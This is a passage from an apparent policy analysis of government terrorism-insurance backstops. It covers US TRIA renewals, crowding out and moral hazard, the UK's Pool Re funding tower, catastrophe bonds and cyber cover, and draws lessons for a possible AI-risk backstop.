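Neither the House bill nor the Senate bill as introduced changes the trigger, the deductible, the federal share or the cap. House members could not propose higher private shares on the floor because leaders used a procedure that bars floor amendments, limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. Lloyd's of London and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted even less change. Both told members they would prefer a "clean" renewal, and Lloyd's said that even seemingly minor changes might cause disruption.

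### Does an expiry date shrink a backstop?

Supporters of expiry dates can compare the program's rules in 2003 and 2014. An attack that would have cost taxpayers $20 billion under the 2003 rules would have made the government money under the 2014 rules. Congress made most of the changes in laws renewing the program, and insurers badly needed those renewals. Snow would have had far less to bargain with in 2005 if the program had been permanent.

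But the bargaining seems to have stopped. Congress last voted to increase the private share in January 2015, and increases since then have come only from the schedule and formula in that law. Timing is probably part of the reason. President Bush signed the 2005 renewal nine days before the program expired and the 2007 renewal five days before. The 2019 renewal became law more than a year ahead, and the 2026 bills are on a similar timetable. Early renewal suits businesses, since a 12-month policy sold in mid-2027 will outlast the current program and a building loan may run for ten years, but it also removes the deadline that forced insurers to make concessions.

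The threat to let the program die was never very credible. A lapse first hurts property owners and lenders, who lobby for renewal alongside insurers. The Mortgage Bankers Association told the House in June that the sector has $5.02 trillion of mortgage debt outstanding. When Congress did let the program lapse, it renewed it within 12 days, with only five House members voting against.

The evidence that a temporary backstop becomes permanent is stronger. If the 2026 extension becomes law, a program created for three years will run for at least 32. Its defenders no longer describe it as a bridge to a private market. Cleaver told the House that the private market, "left alone, will not provide adequate terrorism risk insurance". French Hill, who chairs the Financial Services Committee, quoted the Act's purpose as "a transparent system of shared public and private compensation", leaving out the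 words just before, which call the program temporary. They may be right that private insurers could not manage alone, but Congress has not tested this by shrinking the program since 2020.

Expiry dates also give people a chance to seek a bigger program, as the House did in its 2007 bill. Congress has reduced the program more reliably by writing scheduled changes into law. The 2002 Act raised the deductible each year without another vote, and the 2015 law raised the trigger and lowered the federal share in the same way. The industry retention still rises with premiums. A legislature that wanted an AI backstop to shrink could schedule similar changes in the first law, and it would be prudent to set the price as if the program will never end.

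## Did the US backstop displace private insurance?

The federal government provides free reinsurance that private companies might otherwise sell. An insurer has no reason to pay a reinsurer for losses that the Treasury will cover anyway, so the program may have replaced private cover that would have returned on its own. Economists call this crowding out. But by taking on most of the largest losses, the government may also have made insurers willing to sell terrorism cover, and reinsurers willing to protect the part that insurers keep. *Federal Terrorism Risk Insurance*, by Brown, Kroszner and Jenn, argued that the benefits of a temporary program might exceed its costs because private firms would have time to rebuild their capacity.

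If the backstop mainly crowds out private reinsurance, private reinsurance should grow whenever the government stops covering a layer of losses. If the backstop supports the private market, private cover should shrink whenever the program is in doubt. Both patterns are hard to detect because the program has covered every commercial insurer in the country since November 2002, leaving no comparison group. Reinsurers' capital also grew by nearly 85% between 2014 and 2025, according to figures cited by the Federal Insurance Office, so private terrorism reinsurance might have grown with or without the program.

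### Fourteen months without a program

The period between September 2001 and the Act's passage gives the longest view of a US market without federal cover. By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had let insurers exclude terrorism from commercial policies. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, a lobby of policyholders, cites two figures from supporters of the bill: an industry survey that found over $15 billion of property deals stalled or canceled, and a White House estimate of 300,000 lost jobs (*Business Coalition Submits Comments to Treasury on TRIA Effectiveness Review*, 2026).

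Brown, Cummins and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, found little evidence in construction data that the Act had an effect. Spending on new offices trended downward from January 2001, eight months before the attacks, and hardly recovered after the Act passed. They also found that the steep rise in commercial insurance prices had begun to slow in the third quarter of 2002, before the Act, and that some terrorism cover was already becoming available again.

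They compare this with what happened after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994, which together cost insurers about $37 billion. Reinsurance prices rose, new capital came in and prices eventually fell, all without a federal program. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because Florida and California set up their own insurance pools after those events and reinsurance for the largest disasters stayed limited. In 2002 insurers also had a reason to wait, because the White House had been promising federal help since October 2001.

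In the same paper, Brown and colleagues used share prices to estimate the program's value. They picked 13 dates on which news made the bill more or less likely to pass, then measured how far shares in the affected industries moved beyond what the overall market's movement would predict. If investors thought the Act would help these industries, shares should have risen when passage became more likely.

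Over the 11 trading days around the Senate's final vote on the backstop, shares in property and casualty insurers fell 2.95% relative to the market, those in life insurers 4.68%, and those in insurance agents and brokers 5.03%. Shares in banks, transport companies and real estate investment trusts (listed companies that own property) also fell, while construction shares showed no clear reaction. Shares in banks and real estate trusts had risen when talks on the bill collapsed in December 2001.

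Brown and colleagues offer three explanations for how share prices reacted to the Act. The Act took away insurers' freedom to refuse terrorism cover. It may also have lowered investors' hopes of a more generous rescue after the next attack, or delayed private arrangements that would have worked better. Only the third would be crowding out, and share prices can't distinguish it from the other two.

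Another problem is that shares in life insurers and brokers fell further than those in property and casualty insurers, although the Act left out life insurance and brokers carry almost no insurance risk. Brown and colleagues suggest that investors expected the Act to make insurance markets less efficient in general. Unrelated news could also have pulled down insurance shares that month. The Senate vote and the signing were only four trading days apart, so the falls around each are not independent evidence. The study is good evidence that investors did not expect the Act to benefit industry, but weak evidence about why.

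### What customers have bought since

Customers were slow to buy terrorism cover. In a survey of brokers from early 2003, between 19% and 29% of customers were buying it, depending on customer size. Treasury analyses put the share of policies with terrorism cover at 27% in 2003 and about 60% in 2006. By 2025 it was 76%, according to the Federal Insurance Office. Other measures are less encouraging.

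| Share of commercial insurance that includes terrorism cover | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By number of policies | about 80% | 76% |
| By premium | 63% | 56% |
| By property limits | 75% | 41% |
| By liability limits | 68% | 77% |

Property limits are a better measure of what an attack would destroy than the number of policies, most of which are small. Measured by limits, nearly 60% of insured property had no terrorism cover under the program in 2025. An advisory committee to the Treasury has suggested that some buyers may have moved to other kinds of insurers, though the available data can't confirm this. The fall in coverage doesn't look like a response to the program's rules, which have barely changed since 2020.

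Price is unlikely to be why customers drop terrorism cover, since the average charge has stayed below 3% of the policy's premium. The broker Aon told the Treasury that property terrorism prices have fallen by about 80% since the program began. Free federal reinsurance probably explains some of that fall, but insurers have also gone more than two decades without a certified attack.

Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2013), in *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, found that companies' demand for terrorism cover responds little to price, and less than their demand for property cover does. Companies that could more easily absorb a loss themselves bought less of both. The weak response to price makes it doubtful that the subsidy itself persuaded many companies to buy. Insurers' duty to offer cover may have done more to increase coverage. A government could impose that duty without providing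 free reinsurance, though some insurers might then stop selling commercial policies.

A small private market exists outside the program. Some insurers sell policies that cover only terrorism and pay whether or not the Treasury certifies the attack, and the government shares none of the losses. In 2025 these policies brought in $212 million in premiums, about a quarter of the total for terrorism-only policies and less than a twentieth of the roughly $4.7 billion that insurers earned from terrorism cover inside the program.

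Private insurers will therefore take on some terrorism risk without federal help, but the size of this market is a poor guide to how much they would take if the program ended. Customers buy these policies partly to avoid depending on certification. The policies cost more on average than terrorism-only policies inside the program, but the Treasury doesn't collect data on their coverage limits, so nobody can tell whether customers are paying more for the same protection or buying more protection.

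### Expiry dates as experiments

Each time the program nears its end, insurers have to decide what they would sell without it. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism reports that when Congress left renewal to the last year, its members received policies with "springing exclusions", which would end terrorism coverage if the program expired. Insurers had prepared similar clauses before the 2015 lapse. Members saw fewer of them around the early renewal of 2019, mostly in multi-year policies that ran into 2021. The coalition is lobbying for another early renewal, which may bias its account, but the clauses are written into contracts, and their timing fits the claim that insurers rely on the backstop.

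The federal backstop could still have displaced private reinsurance. An insurer that has relied on free federal reinsurance for years, without arranging a private substitute, would also cancel its cover if the federal reinsurance ended suddenly. To find out whether private reinsurers would replace it, Congress would have to announce a phase-out well in advance and keep to it.

The 12-day lapse in January 2015 was even less of a test. Commercial policies renew fairly evenly through the year, so only about 3% of annual policies would have renewed in those 12 days. Few lenders would have had time to change their terms, and Congress was clearly about to restore the program. The lapse confirmed that insurers would use their exclusions, but it was too short to show much about prices or lending.

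The gradual reduction in federal support from 2016 to 2020 is a better test, though a small one. The Federal Insurance Office reports that it caused no disruption. Insurers could evidently carry somewhat more of the risk, which suggests that the earlier federal share was larger than necessary. But this doesn't show that they could carry all of it. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, whose members include many small insurers, warned the Treasury that much higher thresholds would make terrorism a "bet the company" risk for most of them.

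### Did the subsidy make anyone careless?

An insurer that pays only part of a loss has less reason to avoid it. Suppose an insurer already covers so many buildings on one block that a bomb there would exhaust its deductible. If it adds another building insured for $100 million, its worst-case loss rises by only $20 million, because the government would pay the other $80 million. Without the program, the insurer would have a much stronger reason to look for customers elsewhere.

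Insurers seem to diversify their risk much less in terrorism cover, which the government supports, than in property cover, which it doesn't. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) found this using policy-level data on hundreds of companies. It also found that insurers gave less weight to their own liquidity, meaning the cash they could quickly raise to pay claims, when deciding how much terrorism cover to supply.

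Michel-Kerjan and Raschky call this "tentative evidence for moral hazard", which seems about right. Terrorism risk is concentrated in a few cities, and buyers there may want the cover most, so insurers' terrorism business could be less diversified even without a subsidy. The study also measures how insurers spread their risk, not how carefully they inspect buildings or how much cover they sell.

Defenders of the program reply that insurers still have a great deal to lose, which is truest of large insurers. One with $10 billion of premium in the covered lines would pay $2.2 billion of a $3 billion loss, or 73%. The regional insurer in the earlier example, with $50 million of premium, would pay $28 million of a $100 million loss. The program therefore preserves most of a large insurer's incentive to be careful and much less of a small one's, although $28 million is more than half of the small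 insurer's annual premium.

The evidence on building owners is mostly theoretical. Brown and colleagues argue that free reinsurance makes insurance artificially cheap, so companies spend too little on security. The argument is sound, but the effect may be small because terrorism cover is such a small part of the price of a policy. A company that pays $1 million a year for its whole policy might pay $26,000 of that for terrorism cover, so a 20% discount for better security would save it $5,200. Even if terrorism cover cost five times as much, the discount would be worth $26,000, which is still less than a guard's salary.

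Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, concluded that society could benefit if property owners took somewhat fewer precautions against terrorism. In their mathematical model, terrorists have a fixed budget and spend it where attacks are most likely to succeed. When one target protects itself, they shift to others. Each owner considers the benefit to its own building but not the added danger to its neighbors, so owners as a group spend too much on protection.

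Suppose barriers around one tower cost its owner $1 million and cut its expected losses by $1.5 million, but raise expected losses at other towers by $1.2 million. The owner gains $500,000 by building them, while society spends $1 million to prevent $300,000 of losses. Subsidized insurance reduces this waste by making the barriers less attractive to the owner.

Lakdawalla and Zanjani did not test any of this with data, and their result depends on attackers being able to see the protection. If attackers can't see it, the protection may deter attacks on everyone. Their example is Lojack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Other researchers found that it reduced theft in general because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it.

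The argument would apply only partly to AI. If one developer blocks a criminal from using its model, the criminal may turn to a competitor's, much as a terrorist turns to a softer target. But a developer that prevents its own model from failing doesn't make other models more likely to fail. So if a subsidy made developers less careful about preventing accidents, the harm wouldn't be offset by a reduction in the risk they shift to others.

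### The evidence for each layer

Private reinsurance did reemerge for the losses that insurers keep, contrary to Brown and colleagues' 2004 prediction that a price of zero "virtually guarantees that private reinsurance will not reemerge" while the program lasts. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of federal financial officials, estimated private terrorism reinsurance capacity at $4 billion to $6 billion in 2005 and $6 billion to $8 billion in 2006. By 2023, insurers other than captives reported $76.6 billion of reinsurance that would respond to a terrorist attack.

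The growth is real but much smaller than those figures suggest. The Working Group estimated what the market could supply, while the 2023 total adds up what each insurer could collect after its own worst loss. No single attack would cause all of those losses. About $57 billion of the total was for coinsurance, but the program's $100 billion cap limits the industry's coinsurance to $20 billion a year. Many reinsurers also include terrorism in contracts that insurers buy mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes, so some of the growth may have little to do with terrorism.

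The other $20 billion or so fell within the deductibles, which came to roughly $50 billion that year. Insurers kept most of the risk in that layer. Free federal cover can't directly undercut reinsurers there, because the government doesn't pay for losses within the deductibles. An insurer may prefer to risk its own capital on a loss of that size.

Above the deductible, the federal program probably both helps reinsurers and takes business from them. The regional insurer owes $18 million in coinsurance on its $100 million loss, so $18 million of reinsurance would cover its share above the deductible. Without the program, it would need $90 million. The program therefore removes four-fifths of the potential sale but makes the remaining fifth much easier to supply. In 2025, again excluding captives, 69% of terrorism reinsurance was for losses above the deductible.

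The Reinsurance Association of America told the Treasury that its members' current participation is "contingent on the continued presence of TRIP", the federal program. Companies that believed the government was taking their business would have reason to say the opposite. But reinsurers also have an interest in keeping the program, because it limits the losses their customers can pass on to them.

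Insurers still buy less reinsurance for terrorism than for natural catastrophes, and the amount they buy is growing more slowly. Free federal cover may be part of the reason. But reinsurers supply far less cover for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks than for conventional ones. The government offers the same free 80% share for both, so crowding out can't explain that difference. Reinsurers avoid covering the first kind because a single attack could produce claims from a whole city, and they would probably treat an AI catastrophe the same way.

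The evidence is weakest for the federal layer. Private reinsurers sell almost nothing there, as expected when the government charges nothing upfront for its cover, and nobody knows how much they would sell if the government left. The Working Group estimated private capacity at no more than about $10 billion in 2010 and $6 billion to $8 billion in 2014, compared with the $52 billion that the government would pay after the $90 billion attack in the earlier example. Even several times as much private reinsurance would have left much of the layer uncovered. But the program was already in place when the Working Group made those estimates, so they may understate what reinsurers could have offered without it. The Congressional Research Service concludes only that the future of private cover without the Act "is uncertain".

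Auctioning terrorism reinsurance could have produced better evidence, because it would have shown what insurers were willing to pay and whether private reinsurers could beat the government's price. In the 1990s the Clinton administration proposed auctioning federal reinsurance for natural disasters, with a minimum price that covered expected losses, expenses and a risk premium. Private reinsurers could have taken over any layer they were willing to cover for less. Congress never adopted the proposal, and the Bush administration made terrorism reinsurance free, partly because it thought the government couldn't work out the right price.

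## Pool Re, the UK's pre-funded terrorism reinsurer

Until 1992 British insurers covered terrorism in their ordinary commercial property policies, much as American insurers did before 2001. On April 10 of that year an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in the City of London and killed three people. Reinsurers then said they would exclude terrorism from contracts renewing in January 1993. Insurers did not want to carry the risk alone, so they announced in November that they would exclude it from commercial policies too.

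The government agreed in December to act as reinsurer of last resort. It was still setting up the program on April 24, 1993, when the IRA exploded a truck bomb in Bishopsgate, a few streets from the first bomb. Parliament passed the Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act the following month.

The Act is short. It defines terrorism and lets the government reinsure terrorism losses with public money. Unlike the US law, it has no expiry date and sets no deductibles, caps or surcharges. Those terms are in contracts between the Treasury, the insurers and Pool Reinsurance (Pool Re), a company they created for the purpose. The Treasury reviews the arrangement every five years and can agree new terms with insurers without a vote in Parliament.

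### A reinsurer that insurers own

Pool Re is a mutual owned by the insurers it serves. Membership is voluntary, and more than 100 insurers have joined, according to its latest annual report, Pool Re (2026). It reinsures £1.9 trillion of commercial property and £0.4 trillion of business interruption cover in England, Wales and Scotland.

Suppose a company wants terrorism cover for its offices. Its insurer sells the cover on the same terms as the rest of the property policy, apart from the price, and pays Pool Re a premium to reinsure it. Pool Re spends some of the premium on fees and its own reinsurance, and invests the rest. If the Treasury certifies an attack, the insurer pays the company's claim. The insurer bears its terrorism losses for the year up to its retention, and Pool Re reimburses the rest, with no upper limit. The draft of Pool Re's current contract with members, the *Aggregate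 Excess of Loss Treaty Reinsurance Agreement*, allows Pool Re to pay the company directly if the insurer hasn't paid within 60 days of the money falling due.

This cover includes nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, which US property insurers usually exclude. In the earlier example of radioactive material in an office district, a British building owner with terrorism cover could claim for the contamination. But Pool Re covers only commercial property and lost business income, so it would not help pay for the medical care or lost wages of people who work in the building, as the US program would.

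Since 2019 Pool Re has also covered some businesses that lose income without any physical damage. After the London Bridge attack of 2017, a police cordon closed nearby Borough Market for more than a week, and the terrorism cover of traders with intact stalls did not apply. Parliament amended the 1993 Act to allow such claims. The draft contract covers closures ordered by the police, and up to three months of lost trade if customers stay away from premises within a mile of an attack.

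The UK definition of terrorism is narrower than the US definition in one respect, because attackers must be connected to an organization that uses force or violence to overthrow or influence a government. Treasury guidance confirms that a person acting alone can meet this test if they have such a connection. An accident caused by an AI system would certainly fall outside the Act, and someone who used an AI model to make a pathogen might too if they had no ties to such a group, even if their motive was political.

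### From the first pound to the Treasury's loan

The table shows the layers as of March 31, 2026, and how they would divide three hypothetical losses. All figures are in billions of pounds.

| Layer | Size | £0.85 billion loss | £5 billion loss | £15 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' retentions | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pool Re's fund, primary layer | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
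| Catastrophe bond | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Commercial retrocession | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Rest of Pool Re's fund | 6.99 | 0 | 1.25 | 6.99 |
| Past fees that the Treasury holds to Pool Re's credit | 2.37 | 0 | 0 | 2.37 |
| Treasury loan | No limit | 0 | 0 | 1.89 |

The layers below the loan add up to £13.1 billion. The fund appears twice because Pool Re buys private reinsurance for the middle of the tower. The fund covers most of the losses between the members' retentions and £1 billion. Private reinsurers cover losses from £1 billion to £3.75 billion, and the fund then pays again until it runs out at about £10.7 billion.

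The examples assume that the attack uses up every member's retention. An attack on one district might use up only some members' retentions, and Pool Re's fund would then start paying at a lower total loss.

The £2.37 billion layer protects the Treasury less than the others do, because it consists of fees that Pool Re has already paid the Treasury, not money in Pool Re's investment accounts. After a £15 billion attack, the Treasury would have to return those fees and lend another £1.89 billion, about £4.3 billion in total. In cash terms, the government's exposure begins at losses of roughly £10.7 billion.

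Even that may be slightly generous, because Pool Re's fund includes about £0.5 billion of fees that it owes the Treasury but has not yet paid. Pool Re has up to three years after each year ends to pay that year's fees. The running total of fees seems to include the unpaid £0.5 billion as well.

Above £13.1 billion, the UK scheme has no cap like the US program's $100 billion one, so British policyholders would not have their claims cut proportionally after a very large attack, as long as the Treasury kept lending.

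### What the Treasury charges, and what it lends

Unlike the US government, the British Treasury charges for its guarantee every year, as long as Pool Re's funds exceed £1 billion. It takes half of members' premiums and a quarter of Pool Re's profit. In the year to March 2026, these shares came to £131.9 million and £101.2 million, and the total of £233.1 million was equal to 87% of Pool Re's premium income.

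The Treasury's share has grown, and the latest year accounts for about a tenth of all the fees Pool Re has counted since 2001. The profit share comes from terms that took effect in 2015, when members also gained an annual dividend of the same size. The £1 billion threshold is sensible because the fee would stop after a disaster that emptied the fund, and Pool Re could use its premiums to rebuild the fund.

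In return, Pool Re gets an unlimited guarantee. The regulator therefore does not require it to hold any capital, and it can accept every eligible risk that members bring. Its £13.1 billion is less than 0.6% of the value it reinsures. A private reinsurer with the same exposure would have to limit its cover in central London or raise much more capital.

Nobody else sells unlimited terrorism cover, so it is hard to say whether the Treasury charges too much. However, its fee does not track the risk very well. The part set at half of premium rises when members buy more cover, but the profit share depends mostly on investment returns, so the Treasury earns more in a good year for bonds and shares even if an attack is no more likely.

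Pool Re describes the last layer as a loan facility. It is meant to let the Treasury supply cash quickly while the insurance industry bears the cost over time, whereas a grant would leave the whole cost with taxpayers. If Pool Re survives the attack, it repays the loan from later premiums and investment income. The Treasury also holds a charge over Pool Re's assets, which gives it a claim on them if Pool Re defaults.

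But Pool Re has to repay Treasury money only in circumstances that the agreement specifies, and subject to further agreement between the two sides. If the agreement ends in certain ways, the Treasury loses its right to be repaid.

The size of the loan matters even more than the wording. Pool Re's members pay about £267 million a year in premiums. If all of that went toward repayment, the £1.89 billion loan in the example would take about seven years to repay. A £50 billion attack would require a loan of about £37 billion, which would take almost 140 years to repay at the same rate, even without interest. Pool Re could raise its prices, but its income comes only from customers who buy terrorism cover, and they could stop buying it. The American surcharge has a much broader base because it also applies to customers without terrorism cover. For the very largest losses, Pool Re would probably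 be unable to repay the loan.

### The 2025 treaty

For its first 32 years, Pool Re reinsured policies one at a time. Members declared each risk, priced it from a manual and sent lists of what they had covered. That was a lot of work for a small policy, and Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–2025* (2025) says the old model made terrorism cover hard to sell to small firms.

On April 1, 2025, Pool Re replaced this with a treaty, a single contract that covers a member's whole portfolio for a year. Each member now submits its exposure once, receives one price and pays it in four installments. It chooses one retention for conventional attacks and another for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks as well as damage caused through computers. Each retention applies to the year's total losses, so a member that has used one up in one attack would not pay it again for a second.

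Members used the new freedom to keep more risk. Their combined retentions rose from £275 million under the old system to £452 million in April 2025 and £536 million after the first renewal in April 2026. The Treasury wanted this result, and Pool Re had agreed to return risk to the private market in exchange for the Treasury's continued guarantee.

Britain got insurers to nearly double their share in a year through a regular review and a choice of retentions, without needing an expiry date. The increase started from a very low base, however. Members' retentions, at £536 million, are about 4% of the tower, while American insurers' deductibles total some $65 billion.

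British insurers have contributed differently, through the premiums that built the fund. But a pooled fund does little to reduce moral hazard, because a member still passes most of a large loss to Pool Re. Pricing reinsurance on a member's whole portfolio reduces moral hazard only if the price rises enough when the member's buildings are close together.

### What private investors charge for terrorism

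Pool Re buys most of its private protection as retrocession, which is reinsurance for reinsurers. In March 2026 it placed £2.75 billion of three-year cover with 65 reinsurers, up from 62 a year earlier. The cover costs £46.4 million for the first year, or about 1.7% of the amount at risk. Pool Re says the price fell 14% after adjusting for changes in the risk.

Pool Re's retrocession program is evidence that private reinsurers will accept a layer of terrorism risk above £1 billion, even when it includes nuclear, biological and chemical attacks. The American program leaves that question open. Pool Re's reinsurers take the risk for a known price and with a fixed limit, which averages £42 million each. They are more cautious about covering income that businesses lose without physical damage. Artemis' *Pool Re completes renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement* reports that the 2026 program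 covers such losses for the first time, but only up to £25 million.

Pool Re also transfers terrorism risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. A separate company, Baltic PCC, issues the bonds and holds the investors' money as collateral. Pool Re pays Baltic for protection, and Baltic passes the payments on to investors as interest, on top of whatever the collateral earns. If a defined loss occurs, Pool Re takes some or all of the collateral. Otherwise the investors get their principal back after three years. Because Baltic already holds the money, Pool Re doesn't have to rely on investors to pay after a loss.

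Pool Re issued its first catastrophe bond in 2019 and two more in 2022 and 2025. Artemis reports that the three raised £275 million in total. The later two raised £100 million each, so the first must have raised £75 million, although Pool Re's latest report calls the 2026 issue its "fourth £100 million catastrophe bond".

The bonds issued in 2025 and 2026 work in the same way. Each pays a third of losses between £700 million and £1 billion. If an attack cost members £850 million, each bond would pay a third of the £150 million above the lower limit, or £50 million, and its investors would lose half of their principal. At £1 billion they would lose all of it.

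The bond pays out based on insurers' actual losses. A parametric trigger, which pays when a measured quantity such as wind speed crosses a threshold, is easier for investors to check, but terrorism has no comparable measure. Basing the bond on actual losses also means that it pays when Pool Re needs the money, though investors must trust Pool Re's account of what its members owe.

In 2025 investors demanded 5.90% a year above the return on the collateral, and in 2026 they accepted 5.50%, despite a war in Iran. Pool Re therefore pays £5.5 million a year for £100 million of protection. Investors must think the chance of losing everything in a given year is lower than about one in 18, because at those odds the payment would only cover their expected loss, and they also want a reward for taking the risk.

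The bond costs more than three times as much per pound of cover as the retrocession, mainly because a smaller attack can trigger a payout. Pool Re values the bond partly as a way to attract new investors. Its underwriters say that bond investors understand hurricanes and earthquakes far better than terrorism, and that regular issues help them learn. Investors would presumably need to learn about AI risk in the same way before buying bonds that cover it.

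The two bonds now in force provide a total of £200 million. That makes Pool Re the largest issuer of such bonds among the world's terrorism pools, but the bonds supply only about 1.5% of the money available to pay losses before Pool Re draws on the Treasury's loan.

### Thirteen events in 33 years

Pool Re has paid £634 million (£1.68 billion in March 2025 prices) for 13 certified attacks since 1993 and has never drawn on the Treasury's guarantee. Most of the money went to victims of the Bishopsgate bomb and of the IRA's 1996 attacks on London's Docklands and the center of Manchester. The only claim in the nine years to March 2025 was for £787,000, in 2017.

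The American program has had no certified attacks, so the British record is much better evidence that this type of backstop can settle claims. But that record mostly concerns truck bombs. None of the 13 attacks came close to the size at which Pool Re would need a loan, and the fund has never had to pay for a contaminated city.

Britain can also certify small attacks. On March 23, 2026, arsonists set fire to three ambulances outside a synagogue in Golders Green, north London, and damaged the building. The Treasury certified the attack on April 14. Pool Re paid nothing, because the loss was well within the retention of the synagogue's insurer. US rules do not allow certification of an attack that causes $5 million or less in losses.

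Quick certification can hurt a business that has declined terrorism cover because, as in the United States, it may let the insurer refuse a claim for fire or explosion. Jonathan Gray, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, warns that after certification, "without terrorism cover, there is no claim payment".

About 95% of small and medium-sized firms in Britain have no terrorism insurance, while only about a quarter of commercial policies in the United States lack it. The first figure counts firms and the second counts policies, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

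One likely reason is that British insurers, unlike American ones, don't have to offer terrorism cover unprompted. Pool Re's draft contract requires them to offer it only if the customer asks, and many small firms don't know they need to ask. British insurers also pay for their reinsurance, while American insurers get theirs free.

Pool Re began offering a discount in April 2026 to members that include terrorism cover in their standard policies for small firms at little or no extra cost. Members need six to nine months to change their systems. When Pool Re published its report in July, Gray was still waiting for "the first Member" to include the cover as standard across its commercial property business.

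### Is the fund too big?

Pool Re's fund stood at £7.4 billion in March 2026, almost twelve times the total it has ever paid in claims. One could argue that this money goes unused while most small firms have no cover.

Pool Re invests its fund. About three-quarters is in bonds, mainly corporate bonds, and the portfolio returned 6.9% in the latest year. Pool Re has also committed £128 million to venture capital funds that back security technology.

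But the flow of money looks odd. In the year to March 2026, members paid £266.7 million in premiums, while the Treasury's fee, the retrocession and the bond together cost £292 million. The fund grew only because it made £493.5 million on its investments. The Treasury's fee and the tax on those investments together came to roughly £330 million, more than all the premiums.

Pool Re's member insurers collected £597 million in dividends between 2016 and 2025, nearly as much as Pool Re has paid out for terrorism since it began. The Treasury and the members each take a quarter of the annual profit, and a bigger fund makes a bigger profit, so neither has much reason to want the fund smaller. The businesses whose premiums built the fund get a share of the profit only if their insurers pass it on.

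The case for keeping the money is that future attacks could be very costly. September 11 cost insurers $59 billion. Pool Re wouldn't cover some of that, such as the aviation, liability and injury claims, but the rest would still far exceed its £13.1 billion. Its chief executive, Tom Clementi, gives a chemical or biological weapon used in a large town as an example of an event that could test the guarantee. £7.4 billion is not excessive for a loss like that, and spending it now would only mean that taxpayers start paying sooner after such an attack.

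The critics have a stronger case about who benefits from the fund. Pool Re could use some of each year's investment profit to make cover cheaper for small firms and leave the reserve intact, with £10.7 billion still there to absorb losses before the Treasury has to pay. The new discount is a small step in that direction. Most of these firms lack cover because insurers left it out of their policies, not because they turned it down, so making it standard would matter more than making it cheaper.

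Pool Re holds shares and corporate bonds from around the world, whose prices a bomb in London would barely move. A failure in AI systems that many companies use could push those prices down in the same week that claims arrived, so a government that copied the fund for AI risk would need safer assets, which would earn less. Pool Re also had three decades, with few large claims after 1996, to accumulate £7.4 billion. An AI fund that faced a $10 billion loss in its third year would have collected very little, and the government's loan would have to cover most of the loss.

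## Cyber attacks: extending terrorism cover to a new cause of loss

Until 2018 Pool Re, the UK's pre-funded terrorism reinsurer, covered a factory fire that terrorists started with a bomb, but not the same fire if they started it by hacking the factory's safety controls. In November 2017, after more than two years of work that included a study it commissioned from the University of Cambridge, it announced that it would extend its cover to such attacks (Insurance Journal, 2017). From April 2018, anyone who bought standard terrorism cover from a Pool Re member automatically got cover for these attacks, officially called "Remote Digital Interference" (Willis Towers Watson, *Pool Re broadens its reach*, 2018).

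### What the British wording covers

The cover works as an exception to an exclusion. The draft of Pool Re's current contract with members first excludes any loss that follows from a damaged computer or corrupted data, if the cause was a virus, hacking, phishing or a denial-of-service attack (which overwhelms a system with traffic). It then restores cover for losses that meet three conditions:

- The loss results directly from a physical event such as a fire, explosion, flood or crash, or from damage to buildings or machinery other than computers.
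- The loss consists of repair costs, the policyholder's own lost income, or the cost of canceling an event.
- The attackers are not part of a government, controlled by one or acting for one.

The insurer has to prove that a loss meets the first two conditions. Data, money and cryptocurrency don't count as property, so Pool Re won't pay to restore lost files.

Suppose a terrorist group breaks into a chemical company's network. At one plant it disables the pressure controls, causing an explosion that costs £80 million in repairs and £40 million in lost income. At another plant it only encrypts the computers, and the company loses £15 million while production stops. Pool Re would cover the part of the £120 million above the insurer's retention, but none of the £15 million.

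The condition about governments excludes some of the most capable attackers. The best-known hack to destroy machinery, the Stuxnet worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, is widely attributed to the United States and Israel.

Cyber attacks have a separate retention, so the amount a member recovers after an attack that combines a hack with a bomb can depend on how Pool Re classifies it. In its guide for members, Pool Re (2024) gives the example of an insurer with a retention of £5 million for cyber attacks and £7.5 million for conventional ones. If that insurer lost £14.6 million, it would recover £9.6 million after a cyber attack but only £7.1 million after a conventional one. A member that disagrees with the classification can take the dispute to a senior barrister, whose decision is binding.

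In 2019 Pool Re began covering income lost without physical damage, and by July it had bought its first £40 million of private reinsurance for such losses, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Pool Re secures £40m non-damage business interruption retro cover* (2019). Pool Re has since cut the price of this cover by 60% to encourage more insurers to offer it. But the exception for hacking doesn't apply to this cover. If a hack led police to clear an undamaged shopping center, the shops couldn't claim for their lost income.

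### Which American cyber policies qualify

The US program came to cover cyber attacks without any change to the Act. In 2016 the Treasury confirmed that the program applies to cyber insurance written in any of the covered lines. Insurers earned $5.7 billion of cyber premium in those lines in 2025, down from $6.2 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Insurance Office. That is less than 2% of all premium the program covers.

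At least 11% of the cyber market is outside the program, partly because some insurers write cyber cover as professional liability, which the Act excludes. After a certified attack, the Treasury could therefore reimburse one insurer and not another for nearly identical policies.

Customers accept terrorism cover more often with cyber policies than with commercial policies in general. On policies that cover only cyber risk, the charge for terrorism cover fell from 7% of the premium in 2023 to 3% in 2025.

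The Treasury's 2026 exercise, the hypothetical attack on Virginia data centers and cloud services, suggests that the program could pay a good deal after a certified cyber attack. Insurers estimated that they would owe about $12.9 billion for cyber losses, of which the government would pay $4.4 billion, or 34%, compared with about 25% of property and workers' compensation losses. The higher share for cyber is surprising, because one would expect widely shared cloud losses to stay within insurers' deductibles. About half of the federal money for cyber losses would go to captives, probably because their premiums, and therefore their deductibles, are small compared with the losses they cover.

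### One ransomware attack under both programs

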